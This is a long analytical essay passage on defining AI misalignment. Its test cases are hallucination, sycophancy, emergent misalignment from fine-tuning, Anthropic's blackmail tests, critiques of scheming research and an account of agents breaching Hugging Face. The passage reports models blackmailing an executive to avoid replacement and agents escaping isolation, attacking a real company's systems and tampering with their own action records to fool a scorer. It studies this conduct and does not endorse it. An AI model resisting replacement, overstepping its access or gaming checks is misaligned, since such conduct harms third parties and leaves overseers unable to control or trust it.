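People usually call a system misaligned for a practical purpose, such as predicting what it will do next, deciding how to repair it, or holding somebody to account. A definition may work well for one of these purposes and badly for another.

Knowing whether a system pursues a goal helps a great deal in predicting its behavior. If the hospital forbids the waiting-time agent to send messages, the agent will look for another way to delay registration, such as recommending that the hospital close a desk. The triage program will not look for a way around a nurse who overrules it. Calling both systems "misaligned" because they behave badly would hide this difference, which determines whether to expect a system to defeat the hospital's safeguards. Hägele and colleagues draw a similar contrast between industrial accidents and the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

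But people can also make useful predictions without attributing a goal. The Codex researchers reasoned that training had rewarded the model for continuing code in the style of what came before, so they expected it to continue insecure code with more insecure code, however capable it was. They wanted to detect problems that would not improve, or would get worse, as models became more capable. A sceptic who thinks that Codex only matched patterns could have predicted the same insecure code, which is awkward for the sceptic because this is one of the failures that people worry about when they use the word "misalignment".

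Researchers also need to know what agents tend to do when nobody has asked them to misbehave. *AgentMisalignment*, a set of nine evaluations, defines "intent misalignment" as an agent spontaneously pursuing goals that differ from those of the people who deployed it. It measures how often this happens in realistic settings, not whether an agent could do it if pushed. The definition refers to goals, but the evidence consists of complete records of behaviour, so it supports conclusions about goals only to the extent that the tests separate goals from habits.

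The choice of repair depends even more directly on the distinction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that predicts the reward for that outcome. Improving the first part should reduce incompetent behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But if the second part is systematically wrong, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the system plans more competently for the wrong outcome. The hospital would face this problem if it gave its waiting-time agent a more accurate model of how patients respond to messages.

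The right fix may also depend on which harms people fear most. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence. Someone who worries that models spread misinformation will welcome training that makes them state fewer falsehoods. Someone who worries about a takeover may object to that training unless other safeguards come with it, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could also be better at evading oversight or deliberately underperforming in tests. Both could say they support alignment, so it would be clearer if they said which failure they want to prevent.

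For the triage program, testing whether it could have done better is more useful than determining its goals. If brief retraining fixes the problem, the engineers should replace the staff's old decisions with confirmed diagnoses. If it doesn't, they should add questions to the form. They can make either repair without deciding whether the program wanted to agree with the staff.

Calling a machine misaligned can also make it sound as if the machine is to blame. Großmann argues that people and institutions that delegate tasks to AI, deploy agents or give them resources should remain accountable for the effects. LaCroix's definition helps because it directs attention to particular people. In the hospital, managers chose to use old decisions in place of diagnoses. Staff saw one patient at a time, so they could not easily notice the gap between women and men. The women had no say in what the program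 should treat as success. LaCroix makes similar points about programs that predict crime from arrest records. Arrests partly measure where the police have been, and the communities that suffer most from the errors have the least opportunity to correct them.

Companies also use the label to decide when to intervene. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks whether an agent is properly interpreting the user's instructions in consequential situations, such as transferring sensitive data. The service can stop a conversation, but according to the documentation, a flag does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. A behavioural definition seems right for this purpose, because a monitor that had to establish an agent's goals before stopping a transfer would usually act too late.

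### When the definition is too wide or too narrow

Under task reliability, any output that falls short of the best possible one is misaligned to some extent. The strongest chess program in the world would be misaligned, because it does not play perfectly. A company could describe every increase in a model's skill as progress on alignment, including increases that made a wrong goal more dangerous. If we learned that a system was misaligned, we would know only that something had gone wrong.

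Großmann raises a related problem. If people treat harmful outcomes as proof of misalignment, the word becomes an untestable "catch-all explanation for failure", because intentions are vague enough for almost any bad result to look unintended afterwards. A system can also cause harm by accident while aligned, or be misaligned and never get the chance to cause any. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer architecture in 2000, to the satisfaction of everyone involved. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would be misaligned in retrospect under a definition based on consequences, and it is unclear how many years would have to pass before the question was settled.

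His remedy is to fix the target in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. If the hospital had written down beforehand that the triage program should miss no more than 10% of heart attacks in either sex, nobody could later argue that the hospital had only meant the program to agree with the staff. A target fixed in advance can still be a poor one. The hospital might have written down only an overall miss rate of 20%, which the program could have met despite the gap between women and men.

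A fixed behavioural standard would also suit incident reporting. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said after reports of misbehaving agents that it was "past time" to define standards for when and how companies share misalignment incidents. If companies had to report only harm caused by wrong goals, they could delay while they investigated whether an agent had such goals. Requiring them to report every error would make the important cases hard to find. A rule covering only actions that an agent had no authority to take would avoid both problems, though it would not cover the triage program, which has full authority to send patients home.

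That omission shows the drawback of a narrow definition. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men with heart attacks, the program would send home 200 more women than men because it had learned to give women's symptoms less weight. If misalignment requires a system that is trying to do something else, these extra mistakes might not count as misalignment.

Someone who prefers the narrow definition can reply that we have other words for this harm, such as "bias" and "negligence". Dung, for instance, distinguishes the alignment problem from the larger problem of making AI beneficial. This is a fair reply as long as somebody is working on the larger problem and the law covers it. The narrow definition does damage when people treat it as covering everything that could go seriously wrong. The hospital's lawyers might be right, in the narrow sense, that a program without goals cannot be misaligned, but they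 would still have to explain why the hospital used a program that missed three times as many heart attacks in women as in men.

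## False statements and flattery as test cases

Two common faults of chatbots are stating falsehoods confidently and flattering their users. We can explain both, like the triage program's bias, without supposing that the system plans anything. Researchers have measured both faults and traced them at least partly to training, so they are good test cases for the two questions about reasoning and misalignment.

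### Why pretraining leads to false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would cause some errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday it never encountered, because birthdays don't.

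To make this precise, they compare producing statements with sorting them. Suppose a program has to sort statements into valid and erroneous ones, and half of its examples are valid while the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must also produce errors:

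rate of errors produced ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

The term δ measures the model's miscalibration, or roughly how far its probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and the fraction is also small because each person has 364 false birthdays and one true one. A model with no information about a set of birthdays will misclassify about half the claims about them, so the formula implies that nearly all the birthdays it produces for those people will be false.

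The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the text mentions each capital many times.

This result does not make false statements inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be a very poor model of ordinary text. The result concerns base models, and post-training could teach them to admit ignorance, so it does not explain why finished chatbots still guess.

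### Guessing under a right-or-wrong score

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

- **Guessing:** p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- **Abstaining:** 0

Guessing therefore scores better whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a birthday, where a blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. On 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed could expect to score 10 points and make 3,640 false statements, while one that always admitted ignorance would score zero and make no false statements.

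Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of 3, that threshold is 75%. Someone who is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points from guessing, and should abstain.

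OpenAI gives figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The last two rows work out their scores with and without a penalty, assuming that the answers stay the same:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, 1 point off for each error | −4 | −51 |

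The older model, o4-mini, scores higher on the usual measure although it makes nearly three times as many false statements as the newer one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

The argument is that test scores affect a model's weights indirectly, because developers choose the data, methods and versions that raise their scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple remedy on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the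 remedy improved the score at every penalty they tried.

This is a good explanation of why guessing has been slow to disappear, but it doesn't show that developers had no choice. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy than o4-mini.

### Consistent guessing and indifference to truth

DeepSeek's errors about the birthday are systematic by one standard but not by another. The three dates it gave are scattered across the year and show no consistent bias. But on every attempt the model gave a date when it should have abstained, which is a consistent error. The statistical account predicts both results, since a model can guess every time without giving the same date.

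The false date is not evidence that the model reasoned its way to guessing. A student who bluffs in an exam may think, "I'll get nothing for a blank, so I may as well write something." A model could produce the same answers without any such thought, because selection for high scores favours guessing whether or not the model works out that guessing raises its score.

A better test is to change the stakes. In the 2026 experiment, the models abstained more often when the penalty given in the question was larger, so they were responding to a relevant consideration, though imperfectly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy and would have done better by never answering.

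The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without concern for its truth. They say that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it does have intentions, these come from how it was designed, which was to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a fault in a process that normally perceives the world. In their view, both true and false statements from ChatGPT are bullshit because the same process produces them.

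The fact that ChatGPT doesn't intend to tell the truth proves little, since a rock doesn't either. Hicks and his co-authors reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of claims. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies only to something with "epistemic agency", which language models lack. Hicks and his co-authors could give up the word "bullshit" and still hold that nothing in the process that produces the text depends on truth.

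We can test that claim, and it may be true of some models and false of others. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that models can answer factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that with suitable guardrails they need not. The SimpleQA figures fit this view. When o4-mini gave an answer, it was right about 24% of the time. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had been able to answer the same share of questions correctly and had abstained at random, it would have been right on about 12% of all the questions, but it was right on 22%. It may have been able to answer more questions correctly than o4-mini. It may also have tended to abstain where it would have been wrong, in which case its output did depend on something connected with truth.

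### Lack of knowledge or misalignment

Dung argues that ChatGPT's false and offensive statements were already examples of misalignment in early 2023. OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to insist that 47 is larger than 64, as it did in one conversation, or to express racial prejudice. Dung thinks a lack of capability doesn't explain these outputs.

The claim that less capable systems sometimes behave better is most convincing for offensive statements. A model that has learned more about language may learn that people often answer certain questions with subtle racist stereotypes, while a weaker model would miss this.

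Dung considers ChatGPT misaligned even if it did what OpenAI trained it to do by producing answers that people rated highly. He argues that the ratings were only a means, and that OpenAI's ultimate aim was helpful, honest and harmless text. He describes ChatGPT's goal as a blend of predicting text and winning approval. This goal overlaps with what OpenAI wanted but isn't the same, so he treats misalignment as a matter of degree. A model that sought bad ratings would be more misaligned than ChatGPT was.

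The rival explanation for false statements is lack of knowledge. It explains why a model can't give the right birthday when the date was missing from its training text, however hard it tries. It doesn't explain why the model gives a date at all, since to say "I don't know" it needs only to recognise that it is likely to be wrong. OpenAI points out that this can be easy even for a small model. One that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be.

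What the model registers internally would help to decide between these explanations:

| What researchers find inside the model | What it suggests about the false answer |
|---|---|
| Neither the right answer nor any sign of doubt | The model lacked the knowledge, and could not tell that it did |
| A sign that the answer is unreliable | The model could have abstained |
| The right answer | The model had knowledge that it did not use |

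There is some evidence for the last two. Dung cites Burns and colleagues (2022) and two later studies suggesting that models' internal representations correlate better with the true answers than their outputs do. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which activations helped predict the accuracy of a model's answers and its uncertainty. All these studies tested models that are now old. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead be detecting something that usually accompanies it, such as what most educated people would say. Researchers could check this with questions that most educated people get wrong. They could also strengthen the internal sign of doubt and see whether the model then abstains.

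A model that represented the right answer internally but gave a wrong one would not necessarily be trying to deceive anyone. A popular misconception might have overridden the better information, much as associations can override a mechanism for logic. The result would show that the model had an ability it didn't use, which is enough for misalignment under the definition used for Codex, but it wouldn't show that the model had the wrong aim.

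### How preference training rewards agreement

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can arise from the comparisons that people make during post-training. In a common version of the method, the reward model gives each reply a score r, and training fits the scores to people's choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose replies A and B are equally good, except that A takes the user's side, and raters choose A 55% of the time. The formula then puts A's score about 0.20 above B's. The next stage of training makes high-scoring replies more probable, but limits how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. In the usual form of this limit, training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by e^(0.20 ÷ β), where a smaller β means a looser limit. If β is 0.1 and the model started out giving A and B equally often, it ends up giving A about 88% of the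 time, a much stronger preference than the raters had.

People do seem to have this preference. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time, although readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong.

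They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a human did not significantly weaken these effects.

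The participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A preprint of the same work, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that participants rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. Training on such ratings will encourage more flattery.

The experiment with real conflicts compared a flattering chatbot with a non-flattering one but did not include a group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the non-flattering chatbot making people more willing to apologise. It also did not establish who was in the right. The experiments with invented conflicts partly avoid this second problem, because they used cases where Reddit readers had blamed the person whose role the participants took. The effects in those experiments were larger.

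### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports complaints that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI described the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

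OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, according to its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging anger and impulsive acts. It changed the model's system prompt that night, expecting this to reduce much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

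The update had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery disappeared. The explanation is plausible, but the account doesn't show how much each change contributed.

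Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Those users' approval was poor evidence that the update was safe, since the model had been trained partly to win users' approval. OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the company later said it would add one.

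### What flattery shows about inference and aims

Flattery is more clearly systematic than false statements about birthdays, because the replies tend to favour the user. Reddit readers may not be a reliable standard for who is right, but researchers could avoid relying on them by describing the same quarrel to a chatbot from each person's side. If the chatbot tells both people that they were entirely right and the other entirely wrong, at least one answer must be mistaken.

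Flattering replies can also be subtler than agreement. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". A system that merely repeated the user's opinion would have agreed that the user did wrong. The model may have inferred what the user wanted to hear. It could also have learned to answer self-doubt with reassurance, without inferring anything about this user, because people often respond that way and raters may have rewarded it.

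It is also unclear whether a flattering model has the goal of winning approval or only a habit of taking the user's side. In ordinary conversations, praise wins approval, so the goal and the habit lead to the same behavior. But suppose a user presents a sound plan and mentions in passing that they distrust anyone who praises their work. A model with the habit would still praise the plan, while a model seeking approval might invent a fault. An honest model would say it had found no faults.

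The definitions of misalignment give these verdicts on the two faults:

| A system is misaligned if… | Confident false statements | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| it is trying to do something other than what people want | Not shown, since a guess need not serve any aim | Not shown, since a habit of agreeing would look the same |
| it has goals, in the thin sense, that its designers do not want | Yes, according to Dung | Yes, if assuming that it seeks approval helps to predict its replies |
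| its behaviour departs from what people intended | Yes, since OpenAI ranks a wrong answer below no answer | Yes, since OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it |
| people delegate a task to it and its objective, their information or the choice of whom it serves is at fault | Yes, if a right-or-wrong score guided its development | Yes, if momentary approval stood in for good advice |
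| it does worse than its existing abilities allow | Yes, where it could have told that it was guessing | Yes, if a change of instructions is enough to reduce it |

How we judge a model's flattering behaviour also depends on whose intentions count. Many users liked the flattering replies and rated them well, so the model gave those users what they wanted at that moment. It did badly by users who wanted an honest opinion about a quarrel, and perhaps worst by the other person in the quarrel, who wasn't in the conversation and may now be less likely to get an apology.

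## Harmful personas and unauthorised actions as test cases

Some faults of language models look more malicious than guessing or flattery. After training on a narrow task, some models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some agents take harmful actions that nobody authorised. Researchers often describe these cases in terms of character, motive and scheming, while sceptics think such descriptions go far beyond the evidence.

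### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) notes that matched comparison models did not show the effect, so narrow fine-tuning is not enough to cause it.

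Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, but they did not count a wish for more power.

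Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

In these experiments the model learned from deliberately incorrect text written by another model, so it might have absorbed the attitude behind that text. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, giving it only a score for each of its own answers. Rewarding wrong answers still caused misalignment. The researchers suggest that the training drew on something already in the model, because a single score carries too little information to teach a new character.

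Training on wrong answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. Each component, or feature, is a direction in activation space, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

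From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then steered the original model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction:

steered activation = original activation + strength × direction

This left ten features with strong control over misalignment. Adding the most powerful one, called the "toxic persona" feature, made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on wrong answers. Reasoning models rewarded for bad advice sometimes named a character in their chain of thought, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

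Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could bring misaligned models back almost to normal. When they traced the features to a million web documents from a pretraining collection, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that models learn the character from human writing before fine-tuning. The evidence would be stronger if a model pretrained without such stories resisted the effect.

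The steering experiments show that these features affect behaviour, but calling them "persona" features is an interpretation. The results would be the same if the features represented only how villains talk, and nothing about the model itself.

### A character or a goal

A model that has learned a villainous character answers as a certain sort of person would, without necessarily aiming at any result. Another possibility is that it has acquired a goal, such as harming its users. These readings predict different behaviour:

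| Situation | Learned character | Goal of harming users |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to make money quickly | Openly villainous suggestions | Plausible advice that will lose the user money |
| Good advice now would win trust for worse advice later | Bad advice now | Good advice now |
| The prompt asks for a kindly character | The harm fades | The harm continues in a kindly tone |
| The user spots the flaw in a harmful plan | No particular effort to find another | Another plan with the same result |

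The answer about robbing a bank fits a character better than a goal, since hardly anyone would follow that advice. The personas named in the written reasoning also fit a character, although written reasoning can leave out real causes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. A model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The harm therefore seems to depend on what a question already activates in the model. But those activations might also reflect how much opportunity the question offers for harm, so this is only weak evidence against a goal.

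Testing the second and fourth rows of the table requires conversations longer than a single question and answer. The two readings are also compatible, because villains in stories usually want something. A model that played a villain for long enough, with access to tools, might pursue what the villain wants. The models that learned to exploit scoring flaws may be closer to having a goal. Deception and sabotage would help a system trying to get high scores, though a collection of cheating habits would look similar.

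Even the character reading doesn't fit perfectly. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and found that its responses to openly harmful requests hardly changed. If the model had taken on a consistently harmful character, it would presumably have become more willing to help with such requests.

They also found that answer length could distort the results. They trained the model on bad advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to reverse the effect of the first round of bad advice, and the second round had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round did take effect, and the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure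 code. The later result comes from a different model, so it doesn't refute theirs, but it is a good reason to check whether answer length contributed to their result.

Emergent misalignment is a systematic error, because similar training pushes different models in the same direction. It is misalignment by any definition based on conduct. It probably also meets the conditions proposed for Codex, since the model could give better answers before the fine-tuning and a little more training restores them. But it doesn't establish that the model has a goal, and it is poor evidence of inference. The model might have inferred from the wrong answers what sort of character was speaking, but training could produce the same result without that inference. If villain features make wrong answers more probable, strengthening those features reduces the loss.

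### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested what models would do with access to a company's email. Costa (2026) describes the design in a critical essay, *The Ghost in the Grammar*. The model played "Alex", which monitored email at a fictional company and was tasked with promoting American industrial competitiveness. The messages revealed that another system was about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive responsible for the replacement, was having an affair with a colleague. In one run, the model threatened to tell the board about the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement.

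Anthropic first tested Claude Sonnet 3.6 operating a computer, then used a text-only version of the experiment that it could repeat many times with models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Anthropic also tested the threat of replacement separately from a change in company strategy that conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Either alone could lead to blackmail. Self-preservation therefore can't explain all the results, because models also blackmailed Kyle when nobody was going to replace them. Loyalty to the assigned goal doesn't easily explain them all either, because the threat of replacement could lead to blackmail even when the strategy stayed the same.

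These rates don't estimate how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, and wrote the story so that blackmail seemed the only way to protect the model's goal. Engineers often test systems under extreme conditions to find faults, and these tests did show that safety training had not removed this behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence of how strongly the models are inclined towards it.

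### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1960s, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Observers were impressed, but they had not worked out how often an apt combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only repeated a request for an orange.

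Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Some well-known evidence is anecdotal. GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker online and deceived him by posing as a blind person, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. Other studies lack a suitable comparison. In one, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as evidence of cheating, but the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

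They also say that researchers rarely explain what would distinguish scheming from following instructions. Suppose a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert but also mentions that another is better. Nobody will be alarmed if the model wavers between the two. A model told to finish some sums at all costs, and then to shut down, faces the same kind of conflict, but if it wavers, it may end up in a report about AI systems resisting shutdown. Researchers could test both prompts and see whether the model behaves differently when the conflict involves shutdown.

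Summerfield and colleagues' last objection is to describing models in mental terms. One study found that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a network trained to distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, so the performance doesn't predict what the actor will do in other settings. *AgentMisalignment* reports that giving agents different personalities exposes widespread vulnerabilities. This fits the comparison with an actor, because it suggests that the assigned role matters a good deal.

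The prompt in the blackmail tests gave the model a goal, so following instructions explains part of its behaviour. It doesn't explain why the model chose blackmail, which no instruction mentioned. The criticism applies most strongly to claims about what models are inclined to do when nobody has arranged the situation. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and say they want more rigorous research because they take the risk seriously.

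### Blackmail as a learned pattern

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that blackmail is a pattern models learn from the record of human dealings, and that treating it as a defect of character is a category error. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate in four basic ways, by sharing, by rank, by taking equal turns and by trading at a price. In their account, blackmail combines the coercion of rank with a trade for silence, and lies on a continuum with ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. They argue that post-training makes the cooperative patterns more likely but leaves the coercive ones in place, and that these can return when one side has power over the other and there are few ways out.

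This is a plausible account of where the behaviour comes from, and the villain stories that Vetter and colleagues found support a similar one. But a learned strategy can still serve a goal, as it does for human blackmailers, who also learn from other people that threats work. Sornette and colleagues themselves describe models as selecting "locally effective actions", which is close to saying that they choose means to an end.

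Costa goes further and denies that there is an agent behind the text. She argues that each new token fits the preceding text, and that Anthropic's story made blackmail the most fitting continuation because its emails were full of betrayal. Kyle was deceiving people, his colleagues doubted his character, and the company was abandoning its stated commitment to American interests. She would replace the "blackmail rate" with the probability of a particular continuation given a particular story.

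The proposal usefully draws attention to the story, but the two figures are the same, since the share of runs that end in blackmail is an estimate of that probability. Costa's explanation also seems to fit almost any outcome. She applies it to another Anthropic experiment, in which a model called "Claudius" ran a small shop. Claudius invented a colleague, claimed to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' address and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer. Costa says these statements were coherent with an incoherent situation, because the model had instructions for a real business but dealt with staged suppliers. If both sensible and absurd output can count as coherent, it is hard to see what output would count against her account.

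Experiments could make the disagreement more precise. If the emails left out the gossip and betrayals but kept the threat to the model and the secret, Costa's account implies that blackmail should become rarer. If the emails mentioned that the affair was already public, blackmail would be useless. A model choosing means to an end should then not attempt it, while a model completing a familiar plot might still do so.

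Without such results, the blackmail tests show a systematic error under very specific conditions, and misaligned behaviour. They are also some evidence of inference, because the models connected facts from separate emails and sometimes weighed the risk in writing, but the models could have made the same connections by following a familiar plot. If the models had a goal, it may have lasted only for the duration of the test scenario.

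### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had written a scenario to tempt them into attacking this real company. The Decoder relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the exercises.

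METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the main motive. Its three investigators, one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. An unintended flaw had made many agents' exercises impossible, so they looked for ways to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway.

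Within hours, the agents had found an illegitimate way to produce answers that the scorer would mark correct. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

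This mistake is good evidence that they had a goal. Their days of unnecessary work make sense if they were trying to pass and believed that the scorer would check their methods. If they merely had a habit of submitting any available answer, they would have submitted one on the first day. Like the walker who wanted to reach the station but had a reversed map, they seem to have had a goal and a false belief about how to reach it.

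METR had an AI system tag the apparent reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. The system tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and they think the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's early account may therefore be right about some agents.

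The agents' wish to pass their own exercises doesn't explain everything they did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but might produce information for the other agents. Others shared discoveries they could no longer benefit from.

The records also contain what looks very much like inference. When some agents' working environments kept restarting, others suggested that memory errors caused this, but dropped the idea after several agents reported counterexamples. One agent prepared a risky experiment on the scorer, wrote that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps 20%, and cancelled it minutes before submitting its work. The agents' actions fit what they wrote in these cases, although written reasoning can mislead. The agents sometimes reasoned badly. For example, one predicted the next wave of restarts from very little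 data and was wrong.

Agents often wrote that the attack lay outside their task. One then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One refused to take part, and a few held back from particular actions. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. The agents often tried to get past automated security checks, and some tampered with the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. They rarely wrote about deceiving people, so the evidence for scheming against humans is much weaker than the evidence for cheating.

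### Whether real harm answers the sceptics

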